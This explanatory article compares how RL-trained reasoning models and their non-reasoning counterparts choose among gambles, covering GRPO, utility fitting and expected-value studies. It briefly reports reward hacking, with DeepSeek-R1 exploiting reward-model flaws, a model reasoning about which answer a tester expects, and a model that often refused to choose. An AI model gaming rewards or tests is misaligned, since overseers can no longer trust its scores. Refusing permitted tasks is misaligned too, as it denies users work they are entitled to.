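# Preferences of reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, compared with their non-reasoning counterparts

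## What are reasoning models, and how are a model's preferences measured?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its answer. Developers usually train one with reinforcement learning on tasks that have checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and programming exercises. Its non-reasoning counterpart is a model from the same family or base that answers directly. Both kinds also answer questions that have no answer key, such as choosing between a sure $60 and a gamble on $100, choosing between one life and five, or deciding how much of a sum of money to keep. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups put questions like these to both kinds of model to find out whether training for reasoning also changes a model's choices.

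### From a base model to a reasoning model

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions. Three more stages often follow. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate written example answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it trains on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one. In reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model samples its own answers and is rewarded for those that pass a check by a program or against an answer key.

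The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe that replaced the reward model in the older method of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model is a second network that predicts which answers people would like. RLVR instead uses a function that checks the answer. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, including automatically checkable signals and excluding models of human preference.

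The Allen Institute for AI trained its open reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and released checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) along the way (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). It used the same three methods, with different data, to train Olmo 3 Instruct, a sibling model that answers directly. So "non-reasoning" describes how a model answers, and a non-reasoning model may still have been trained on verifiable rewards.

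The same caution applies to an older and widely used pair from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company trained both the chat model DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, so R1 is not V3 with extra training.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first ran reinforcement learning directly on V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its answers grew longer during training, although the reward did not depend on length, but they also mixed English with Chinese and were hard to read. R1's training was therefore more complicated. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the company first fine-tuned V3-Base on an initial set of chains of thought, some of them from R1-Zero, and ran reinforcement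 learning on reasoning tasks. It then started again from V3-Base, fine-tuned it on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, and ran reinforcement learning on a broad mix of prompts.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a shorter process for V3, with SFT on 1.5 million examples followed by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used an internal R1 model to help produce the reasoning examples, and the reinforcement learning included math and coding problems scored by a rule-based checker. Neither V3 nor R1 had a DPO stage, but the reward models used during reinforcement learning serve a similar purpose. If V3 and R1 differ in how they gamble or share money, RLVR could be the reason, but V3 also had some RLVR, and the two models were trained on different SFT data.

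### One step of reinforcement learning

Both DeepSeek models were trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that first appeared in the company's earlier DeepSeekMath work, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Olmo 3 uses a modified version.

The model receives a problem and samples a group of answers to it. For R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 32 problems per step. A checker then scores each answer: 1 if the final result is correct, 0 if not. (R1-Zero's reward also had a format part, for putting the reasoning between the right tags.) Next the algorithm computes an advantage for every answer:

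advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the group has eight answers and two are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages sum to zero, since two times 1.73 balances six times 0.58.

Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It keeps the change small by limiting the credit it gives for shifting an answer's probability in one step and by penalizing drift from a reference copy of the model. Every token of an answer gets the same advantage, so when a chain of thought goes off track but backtracks and ends on the right number, all of its steps are reinforced, including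 the ones that went off track.

How much the model learns from a problem depends on how evenly its answers split between correct and incorrect. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that with right-or-wrong rewards, the update equals a direction (correct answers minus incorrect ones) multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G, where G is the size of the group and k is the number of correct answers. This multiplier is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It is 0.433 in the example, reaches its maximum of 0.5 when four of the eight answers are correct, and is zero when all eight are right or all eight are wrong. If the model solves a problem a quarter of the time, about one in ten groups of eight will produce no update.

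Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes more weight. A single correct answer among eight, for example, would get an advantage of +2.65. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, which leaves advantages of +0.75 and −0.25 in the worked example. Another variant, DAPO, keeps the division but discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward.

The reward in RLVR depends only on whether a final answer matches a key or a program passes its test cases. It doesn't score choices about lotteries, lives or fairness, so if RLVR changes how a model gambles or splits money, it does so as a side effect. R1's final round of reinforcement learning also used reward models for general prompts. Guo and colleagues trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had compared, and another for safety on 106,000 labelled prompts. They used these rewards only in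 the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led R1 to exploit flaws in the reward models.

### Reading a preference off repeated choices

In this literature, a language model prefers x to y if it picks x more often than y when offered the choice many times. This definition doesn't depend on whether the model has feelings, and a model can meet it even if it says it has no preferences when asked directly.

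Researchers usually measure a model's preferences with forced choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked the model which it would prefer, allowing only the letter as a reply. They used 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. Because a language model samples its output at random from a probability distribution, they repeated most questions ten times at the default randomness setting, swapped the order of the two options, and pooled the counts. The share of replies that favour an outcome is its choice probability in that pair.

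*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) used the design in its plainest form: 144 scenarios make 10,296 possible pairs, and ten queries for each pair make 102,960 queries. A table of ten thousand percentages is hard to read, so researchers fit a random-utility model to it. The version named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone gives each outcome a utility that varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ². The outcome with the higher draw wins, which gives

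P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If the means lie one unit apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time; at two units it should pick x about 98% of the time. The fitting runs backwards, from observed percentages to the means and variances that best reproduce them.

If a model mostly picks x over y, y over z, and z over x, no set of mean utilities can reproduce all three majorities. Mazeika and colleagues therefore measure how coherent a model's preferences are by how accurately the fitted utilities predict choices left out of the fitting.

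Utilities that fit a model's choices well may still not affect what it does outside the questionnaire. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted Thurstonian utilities to thousands of forced choices per model and topic. As expected, saving more members of the same group almost always had a higher utility (mean rank correlation 0.9998). Yet the paper reports, in its subtitle, a gap between utility and behaviour.

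For gambles, researchers often use a logistic curve in place of the normal one. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, offered a sure amount S or a chance p of winning G, and modelled the probability of gambling as

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^−(τ·d + b)), with d = pG − S

Here d is the gamble's advantage in average payoff, τ measures how sharply the choice responds to that advantage, and b is a fixed bias towards or away from gambling. If b is zero and τ is 0.2 per dollar, a gamble worth $10 more on average than the sure amount is chosen about 88% of the time. If τ is zero, d has no effect on the choice.

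A model's choice can depend on the order of the options, which complicates measuring its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, to choose between $3,000 and a car. It replied "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both when it was $1,000. They conclude that the model always answers "A" when it is indifferent but the question doesn't let it say so. In support, they show that fitted utilities predict held-out choices considerably better when answers from both orders are pooled.

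This interpretation is plausible for GPT-4o, whose choice moved sensibly with the price, but it is less safe to apply to models in general. Tak and colleagues had Olmo 3 7B Instruct choose between an urn with known odds and one with unknown odds. It seemed neutral between them, but it had largely been following the order of the options, which they count as a failure to respond to the task. Pooled percentages look the same whether a model is neutral or follows the order.

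### Expected value, expected utility and the four axioms

The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A 70% chance of winning $100 has an expected value of $70, so a chooser who maximizes expected value takes it over a sure $60.

Expected utility is the same sum with each payoff replaced by how much the chooser values it. If the value of money is its square root, each further dollar counts for less. The gamble is then worth 0.7 × √100 = 7 and the sure $60 is worth √60 ≈ 7.75, so the chooser takes the sure amount. This is ordinary risk aversion, and the chooser can be coherent. Expected-value maximization is the special case in which utility rises linearly with money, which economists call risk neutrality.

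John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what it takes for choices among lotteries to fit some expected-utility function. Tak and colleagues, who built a test for each of the four conditions, state them in roughly this form:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the chooser ranks one above the other or is indifferent. Asked to compare $100 today with $105 tomorrow, it does not reply that they are incomparable.
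- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M as N, then L is at least as good as N. A chooser who takes a mug over a notebook and a notebook over a pen takes the mug over the pen.
- Continuity: if L is better than M and M better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. Some chance of $30, with $10 otherwise, is exactly as good as a sure $20.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. Whoever takes $30 over $20 also takes a 67% chance of $30 over a 67% chance of $20, when both pay $10 otherwise.

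A chooser satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries exactly as the chooser does. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, stresses the limits of such results. Satisfying the axioms shows that some objective fits the choices, but it does not show which one, and that objective could be terrible.

Andrews also points out that continuity conditions place no restriction on choices among a finite set of options, so no finite questionnaire can refute them. In their continuity test, Tak and colleagues check whether a model switches only once between the sure $20 and the mixture as the chance of $30 rises from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. This is a sensible test of orderly choice, but it relies on more than the continuity axiom. In both this test and their independence test, they also tell the model to maximize its monetary gain,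 so a high score partly reflects the ability to pursue a stated goal correctly, which is different from having that goal unprompted.

### Decisiveness, consistency and expected-value maximization

The studies use "rational" for at least three different properties, and a model can have one without the others. Decisiveness is how much a model's answers agree when it is asked an identical question repeatedly. Consistency is how much its answers agree when the same preference is measured in different ways, such as by reordering the options, rewording the question, or asking for a price instead of a choice. Expected-value maximization is choosing the option with the higher average payoff.

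*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) gives formulas for decisiveness and order consistency. Let p be the share of ten replies that pick a given option. Decisiveness is the larger of p and 1 − p, averaged over questions, so it runs from 0.5 to 1. Order consistency is 1 minus the difference in p between the two orders of the options, also averaged over questions. The table shows both measures for four imaginary models, each choosing between a 70% chance of $100 and a sure $60, ten times in each order.

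| Model's habit | Takes the gamble when listed first | Takes the gamble when listed second | Decisiveness | Order consistency | Choices with the higher expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first option listed | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| A coin toss | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| Always the sure $60 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Always the gamble | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

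The model that always takes the first option is fully decisive but entirely inconsistent. The model that tosses a coin is consistent, but it is not decisive and does not maximize expected value. The model that always takes the sure $60 is decisive and consistent but does not maximize expected value, and the square-root utility above would fully explain its choices.

A model can also maximize expected value without being decisive or order-consistent, but only when the options have equal expected value. If the gamble is instead a 60% chance of $100, both options are worth $60. A model that takes the gamble seven times in ten when it comes first and three times in ten when it comes second has a decisiveness of 0.7 and an order consistency of 0.6, but loses no expected value. When the expected values differ, a model that always takes the higher one must be decisive and order-consistent.

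Some measures of consistency depend partly on attitude to risk. Ge and colleagues also compute frame consistency, which compares a choice among gains with the matching choice among losses and gives full marks when the choice reverses. This is correct for an expected-value maximizer, which prefers a 70% chance of winning $100 to a sure $60, and a sure loss of $60 to a 70% chance of losing $100. But a consistently risk-averse chooser would take the sure amount both times and score zero on this pair, without violating any of the four axioms.

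Mazeika and colleagues pool choices across the two orders in which a pair of options is presented. After pooling, a model that chooses at random and a model that always takes the first option both select each option 50% of the time, so a random-utility fit assigns them the same utilities. To tell them apart, a study has to report the choice shares for each order separately.

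## Do reasoning models choose more like expected-value maximizers?

When a question states every payoff and probability, reasoning models choose the option with the higher expected value far more reliably than models that answer directly. The broadest evidence comes from Ge and colleagues, who gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people. It is less clear that reasoning models still maximize expected value when the numbers are missing or presented within a story.

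### Three pairs of lotteries, 20 models and 360 people

Ge and colleagues built their whole study from three pairs of lotteries. Each lottery pays the stated amount or nothing.

| Option A | Expected value of A | Option B | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | $33.00 | 34% chance of $96 | $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $4,000 | $3,500 for certain | $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | $0.70 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.80 |

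Every pair also has a version with losses, such as an 80% chance of losing $5,000 against a certain loss of $3,500, which makes six questions with stated odds. Another 48 questions replace the odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each lottery. Each of the 54 questions appears with the options in both orders and with each of three instructions (reply with the letter only, add one sentence of explanation, or add a brief mathematical explanation), which gives 324 prompts per model. Each model answered every prompt ten times at temperature 1, which lets its answers vary.

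The lotteries resemble well-known ones from behavioural economics, with the numbers altered so that a model can't just recall the usual answer. The 360 participants, all from the United States, chose from the same pairs and were paid an average of about $24 an hour. Seven of the models are commercial. Three of these are reasoning models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1), and Ge and colleagues call the other four conversational (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek's chat model and Claude Haiku 4.5). The remaining 13 are open models and checkpoints from the training of Olmo 3.

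For every question, Ge and colleagues computed how often a model picked a given option and correlated these shares with the choices of a hypothetical chooser who always maximizes expected value. The correlations were between 0.86 and 1 for the three commercial reasoning models and below 0.5 for all four conversational models. For the human participants, the correlation was only 0.14, probably because people tend not to maximize expected value on lotteries of this kind. No commercial model closely matched the participants' choices, and the highest correlation with them was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. When Ge and colleagues simulated the answers 1,000 times from the observed shares, the difference between the two groups of models remained (p < 0.001).

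Correlation is an odd way to measure how closely a model matches the maximizer, though. It ignores how much the choice shares vary, so a model that took the higher-value option seven times in ten on every question would correlate perfectly with the maximizer. A low correlation also doesn't have to mean risk aversion. A model that always takes the first option listed has a correlation of zero with the maximizer, but its choices don't depend on risk. The conversational models in this study were sensitive to order, so some of their distance from the maximizer probably has nothing to do with risk.

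The commercial models also differ in ways other than reasoning, as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 do. The open models allow closer pairings: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen3-30B-Instruct with Qwen3-30B-Thinking, and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct with Olmo-3-7B-Think. In all three pairs, the second model is much closer to the expected-value maximizer. On the questions with stated odds, the open reasoning models correlate with one another at 0.98 or more. Larger models also tend to be closer to the maximizer, but size doesn't explain the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models, since both models in each pair are the same size.

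Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is the key difference. Qwen2.5-Math-7B specializes in mathematics rather than long deliberation in general, so it is less clearly a "reasoning model" in the usual sense. It still falls in the same group, which suggests that practice at calculating may explain the difference.

### The pairs differ mainly in decisiveness

To describe the choices in more detail, Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory, the account of human risk-taking that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. It has four parameters. A payoff x has the value

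v(x) = x^σ for gains, and −(−x)^σ for losses

and a probability p gets the weight

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

A lottery that pays x with probability p, and otherwise nothing, is then worth U = w(p) · v(x). The model picks option A over option B with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(U(A) − U(B)))

If σ is below 1, each additional dollar counts for less, and if γ is below 1, small probabilities count for more than they should. The parameter β sets how strongly the difference in worth between options affects the choice, with separate values for gains and losses. Ge and colleagues let β range from 0.01, where the choice is almost a coin toss, to 1,000. An expected-value maximizer would have σ = γ = 1 and both β values at 1,000.

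These are the fits for the questions with stated odds:

| Model | σ | γ | β, gains | β, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.84 | 0.75 | 57 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.85 | 0.82 | 1,000 | 403 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.94 | 0.85 | 56 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.87 | 0.81 | 726 | 1,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.88 | 0.81 | 215 | 121 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
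| DeepSeek's chat model | 0.86 | 0.82 | 181 | 149 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 832 | 711 |
| Human participants | 0.87 | 0.79 | 96 | 0.01 |

The two DeepSeek models have practically the same σ and γ, but R1's β values are more than four times as high. Both Qwen pairs also show only small differences in σ and γ, while β rises from about 57 to at least 726 for gains and from nearly zero to at least 403 for losses. Only the Olmo pair seems to differ in preferences as well, with σ rising from 0.88 to 1.33.

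With σ = 0.87, γ = 0.81 and payoffs scaled so that the larger prize in a pair counts as 1, the formula implies that a chooser with β = 1,000 picks a 33% chance of $100 over a 34% chance of $96 about 99% of the time. That share falls to 71% at β = 200 and 55% at β = 50. On this reading, the non-reasoning models favor the same options as the reasoning models but choose them less consistently.

Ge and colleagues also call β "decisiveness", which can mislead because nearly all the models in the study answer fairly consistently when a question is repeated. The formula has no term for the order of the options, so a model that always picks the first option gets a β near zero, as does one that answers at random. The values of 0.01 for losses in the two Qwen Instruct models could come from either behavior.

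### Why the fitted numbers don't reveal a risk attitude

The three pairs of lotteries are not enough to conclude from the Olmo row that reasoning training turned a slightly risk-averse model into a risk-seeking one. Two quite different sets of parameters predict exactly the same choices on those pairs.

One pair offers an 80% chance of $5,000 or a sure $3,500. With σ = 0.87 and γ = 0.81, the 80% chance gets a weight of 0.737 and the $5,000 a value of 5,000^0.87 ≈ 1,652, so the gamble is worth about 1,218. The sure $3,500 is worth 3,500^0.87 ≈ 1,212, about half a percent less. With σ = 1.33 and γ = 1.16, the weight is 0.824 and large prizes count for much more, so the gamble is worth 32% more than the sure amount. For all three pairs, the table shows the worth of the higher-value option divided by the worth of the other.

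| Pair | Ratio of expected values | σ = 0.87, γ = 0.81 | σ = 1.33, γ = 1.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% of $100 over 34% of $96 | 1.011 | 1.013 | 1.019 |
| 80% of $5,000 over a sure $3,500 | 1.143 | 1.005 | 1.325 |
| 20% of $4 over 10% of $7 | 1.143 | 1.038 | 1.089 |

Every ratio is above 1, so both sets of parameters favour the higher-value option in every pair. The loss versions mirror the gains. With β at 1,000, either chooser would take the higher-value option at least 97% of the time, so an observer couldn't tell them apart from these answers alone.

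Yet they have different attitudes to risk. The chooser with σ = 0.87 and γ = 0.81 values a coin flip for $100 or nothing at about $43.50, so it would rather have a sure $45. The one with σ = 1.33 and γ = 1.16 values the same flip at about $58.70, so it would turn down a sure $55. Each choice gives up $5 in expected value, but the study didn't include these questions.

The same ambiguity appears within the paper. GPT-5.1's main fit is (0.87, 0.81), but Ge and colleagues' 95% interval for its σ runs from 1.28 to 1.35. A version of the formula with a separate term for loss aversion gives (1.33, 1.16). All of these values describe a model that nearly always picks the higher-value option. The human participants' σ is 0.87 in one version and 0.04 in the other. Ge and colleagues say that the parameters are hard to determine and that readers should trust the broad comparisons more than the estimates.

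The human row differs from GPT-5.1's main fit by only 0.02 in γ, which is just enough to make the sure $3,500 worth more than the gamble (1,212 against 1,202).

A chooser who takes probabilities at face value (γ = 1) picks the higher-value option in all three pairs if σ is anywhere between about 0.73 and 1.24. The pairs therefore rule out a square-root chooser (σ = 0.5), who would take the 34% chance of $96 and the sure $3,500, but not someone who would sell a coin flip for $100 at $40. The study shows that reasoning models are not strongly risk-averse on these lotteries and that they answer much more uniformly than their counterparts. Testing whether they are exactly risk-neutral would require a finer set of questions.

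### A finer grid, with thinking switched on

Tak and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen3-4B, a small open model that has a thinking mode. They had it choose between a sure $10, $20, $50 or $100 and a gamble with a 30% to 70% chance of winning. The gamble's expected value ranged from 15% below the sure amount to 15% above it. Unlike in some of their axiom tests, they did not instruct the model to maximize its gain.

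With thinking on, the fitted curve jumps from almost never gambling to almost always gambling close to the point where the two expected values are equal. Risk neutrality predicts a sharp switch at that point. This grid can distinguish attitudes to risk that the three pairs can't. For example, if the choice is between a sure $20 and a 40% chance of $55, which is worth $22 on average, a risk-neutral chooser gambles. The chooser with σ = 0.87 and γ = 0.81 would value the gamble at about $19.50 and keep the $20.

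Models without thinking mostly produced much flatter curves, meaning that improving a gamble hardly raised their chance of taking it. The Qwen3 comparison uses the same weights with and without thinking, so it is cleaner than any comparison of separately trained models. The difference in Qwen3 therefore arises when the model thinks before answering, regardless of what training made that thinking useful.

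Two further fits support the same conclusion. Tak and colleagues estimated how much weight Qwen3-4B gives to each stated probability and found that the weight was close to the probability itself, so a 30% chance counted for about 30%. The exponent on payoffs, which corresponds to σ, was close to 1.

The test for losses used coin flips that could win $5 to $14 or lose $5 to $14, which the model could accept or reject. λ is the number of dollars the model needs to stand to win for each dollar it might lose. Someone with λ = 2 accepts the risk of losing $6 only if the possible win is above $12. Qwen3-4B with thinking on had a λ of about 1, so it accepted roughly whenever the possible win exceeded the possible loss. People typically have a higher λ. The fits for several non-thinking models made no sense, including some where a larger possible loss made acceptance more likely.

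### Ties, prices and delays

Reasoning models can also have strong preferences when neither option has a higher expected value. Tak and colleagues offered a prize for drawing a red ball from one of two urns. One held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in an unspecified mix. Qwen3-4B with thinking on strongly preferred the urn with the known mix, as did most of the other models, with or without thinking. People show this ambiguity aversion too, but less uniformly.

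Always taking the known urn is consistent with maximizing expected value. Expected-value calculations do handle unknown odds badly, but a chooser with no information about the second urn has no reason to expect more black balls than red, so both urns offer a 50% chance. To show that the model would give up expected value to avoid ambiguity, the test would need a known urn with slightly worse odds, such as 23 red balls out of 50.

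A preference for the safe option at a tie turns up elsewhere. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026)

 gives the share of gambles that recent models accepted, sorted by whether the gamble was worth more than the sure amount, less, or the same. GPT-5.2 took 99% of the better gambles, 3% of the worse ones and 28% of those that were exactly equal. For GPT-5 nano, a small reasoning model, the shares were 99.9%, 0.2% and 14%. GPT-4o mini, an older model that answers directly, makes a telling contrast in the table of *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*: it took 83% of the better gambles but also 54% of the worse ones, and 57% at ties. The newer models appear to follow expected value first and to let caution decide only when expected value doesn't.

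Tak and colleagues found an inconsistency in prices that is harder to explain away. They asked for the lowest price at which the model would sell small items such as a mug or a notebook, and the highest price it would pay for them. People usually ask more to give up an item than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. Qwen3-4B with thinking on did the reverse, with an average selling price of $5.17 and an average buying price of $7.89. Someone could sell it an average item for $7.89, buy it back for $5.17, and gain $2.72 each round.

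The wording of the selling question explains little of this. The selling price was $4.13 when the item was an unexpected gift that somebody else wanted to buy, and $3.84 when the owner wanted to get rid of it. Tak and colleagues suggest that models trained to be helpful default to fair prices instead of bargaining for themselves. Every model they tested had the reversed gap, so it isn't specific to reasoning models.

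With thinking on, Qwen3-4B's fitted choices imply that it requires less compensation for a longer wait, which is backwards. Choices by the larger Qwen3-8B imply that it requires more for a longer wait, with or without thinking.

In these tasks, the prompt doesn't give the dollar value of a mug or a two-week wait. The model has to value them itself, and thinking first doesn't seem to make its valuations coherent.

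### The same odds inside a story

*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) kept the odds but put them in a narrative. The models played a chief executive, a coach or a head of state, and chose among three courses of action with the same expected value: a certain gain of 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point, or a 25% chance of 2 points. Every scenario had one version about seizing an opportunity and another about averting a loss, where prospect theory predicts more risk-taking.

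Payne scored the safe action 0, the middle one 1 and the riskiest 2, then subtracted the average score in the gain version from the average in the loss version. A positive difference fits prospect theory. Payne tested Claude Sonnet 4, with thinking off and on, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, with 25 runs per version.

| Scenario | Claude Sonnet 4, thinking off | Claude Sonnet 4, thinking on | o3 |
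|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | +1.80 | +1.68 | +1.64 |
| Career change | −0.56 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Business merger | +0.08 | −0.24 | +0.08 |
| Maritime crisis | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.28 |
| Border dispute | +0.64 | +0.56 | +0.27 |
| Border dispute, in French | +0.40 | +0.45 | +0.13 |
| Trade route | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.08 |

Turning thinking on barely changed Claude's scores, except in the merger scenario. Across the five models in the study, Payne found no systematic difference between those that reason before answering and those that don't. By contrast, Tak and colleagues tested one model both ways and got flat curves with thinking off and steep curves with it on.

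The two results are compatible, however, because all of Payne's options have the same expected value, so a model that maximizes expected value can pick any of them. The scenarios measure how models break ties, and models break them based on the story. In the maritime crisis, o3 sometimes calculated that all three actions were worth 0.5 points and then chose a military response to deter the other side. In other runs, it made the same calculation and chose to negotiate.

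Another problem is that the championship game, which produced by far the largest effect, doesn't distinguish prospect theory from a sensible attempt to win rather than maximize points. In the gain version, the score is level with two minutes left. The safe action guarantees a lead, while the riskiest gives a 25% chance of one, so a coach who wants to win should play safe. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind and no available action can plausibly close the gap, so the coach loses nothing by attacking. The models played safe in 89% of the level games and took the riskiest action in 86% of the losing ones, which fits both explanations. The military scenarios are better evidence, but their effects are smaller. For o3, two of the four reached statistical significance.

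Payne then gave GPT-4o and o3 the decision problem in mathematical notation, without the stories, and the framing effect disappeared. o3's answer was indifference in all 200 runs, and GPT-4o's was in 196 of 200. When the prompt required a choice, both models took the certain option every time, in both the gain and loss versions. In a typical answer, o3 calculated that the three values were equal and picked the risk-free option as a natural way to break the tie. GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model, so reasoning training isn't necessary to avoid the framing effect when the problem is stated in mathematical notation.

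### A game with an infinite expected value

In the St. Petersburg game, maximizing expected value conflicts with sensible behaviour. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The chance of stopping at toss n is 1/2^n and the prize is 2^n dollars, so each possible stopping point adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. A strict expected-value maximizer would pay any entry fee, but people offer only a few dollars.

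Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models, 30 times each at a temperature of 0.7, for the most they would pay. Of the 28, 26 named a finite sum, and the median was $10, which looks like human caution.

They then stopped the game after 20 tosses, with a prize of 2^20 dollars if no heads had appeared. The 20 tosses contribute $1 each and the final prize contributes another $1, so the expected value is $21. Huang and colleagues classed 26 of the 28 models as following that expected value.

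The shortened game is never better than the original. Any sequence of tosses that ends within 20 pays the same in both, and any longer one pays more in the original. The median bid for the original was $10, so many of these models must have offered more for the worse game. No utility function that prefers more money to less can produce that pattern, even a risk-averse one. The simplest explanation is that the models calculated the shortened game's expected value and bid that, but bid a reasonable-sounding number for the original because its expected value isn't usable as a bid.

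Calculating the expected value is not enough to make a model act on it, either. In another version of the prompt, with instructions to calculate the expected value before naming a price, only five of the 28 models gave an infinite bid.

Huang and colleagues switched thinking off for most of the models. The exceptions included o3 and Grok-4, which ran at medium reasoning effort. The prompt allowed only a number as the reply. The study therefore can't show that reasoning models differ from their non-reasoning counterparts. It does show that a model can bid an exact expected value without a visible chain of thought, and that such a bid on one question is a poor guide to what the model will bid on a closely related one.

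### Value in general, or only when the question looks like a sum?

The evidence so far suggests that reasoning models follow expected value only when the prompt contains all the information needed to calculate it and one option is best. When that information is missing, as when they are asked to price a mug, they are no more coherent than other models. When the options have equal expected value, they choose the safe one or are guided by the story in the prompt.

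Tak and colleagues printed a chain of thought that suggests why a money question might look like an exercise to a model. Qwen3-8B was asked whether it preferred $20 or $30. Its reasoning goes back and forth over whether an AI can receive money and which answer the user is probably testing for. It concludes that the right reply is "Indifferent", yet the final answer is $30. This is a single example, but it reads much more like an attempt to find the expected solution than like a wish for money.

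The options in Payne's stories always had equal expected value, so the results can't show whether a model would give up expected value for the sake of the narrative. A stronger test would put options with unequal expected values into realistic settings and check whether the model still chooses the one with the highest.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, ran a similar test on models from 2026. They had models choose between a sure payoff and a gamble with even odds, and varied the sure payoff to find where each model switched. Some versions used money, game tokens or computer chips as payoffs, and others placed the choice in a realistic scenario. They report that many of the newest models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, treat nearly all of these choices as purely numerical problems and give surprisingly little weight to what is at stake, including legal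 and moral constraints. They conclude that recent models are more stable because these models use expected value as their decision rule.

This widens the range of questions on which models behave like maximizers, but it doesn't quite settle the matter. The vignettes still contain two payoffs and a probability, so a model can still calculate expected value. All the gambles also have even odds, which leaves out the small chances of extreme outcomes where maximizing expected value differs most from being cautious.

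The study's comparison of successive OpenAI models also complicates the role of reasoning. Mikaelson and colleagues offered a 50% chance of 20 tokens, worth 10 on average, against sure amounts from 5 to 15. GPT-4.1 was indifferent at about 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5. They count 9.5 as perfect risk neutrality, which fits a model that prefers the gamble to a sure 9 but takes a sure 10 when the two are tied. They ran all these models with the built-in reasoning mode off, although half of the conditions asked for an explanation before the answer. So newer models have moved towards expected value even without their usual long deliberation. Reasoning training could have changed how they answer directly, but so could larger size or different data, and a comparison across generations can't separate these explanations.

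Claude Opus 5 is an exception to this pattern. Mikaelson and colleagues found that it was more risk-averse than the other leading models and more responsive to the setting. Its successor, Opus 5.5, was even more risk-averse and often refused to choose. So a recent and highly capable model does not have to be risk-neutral, even on questions that give all the numbers.

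## Are their choices more consistent when the question is asked differently?

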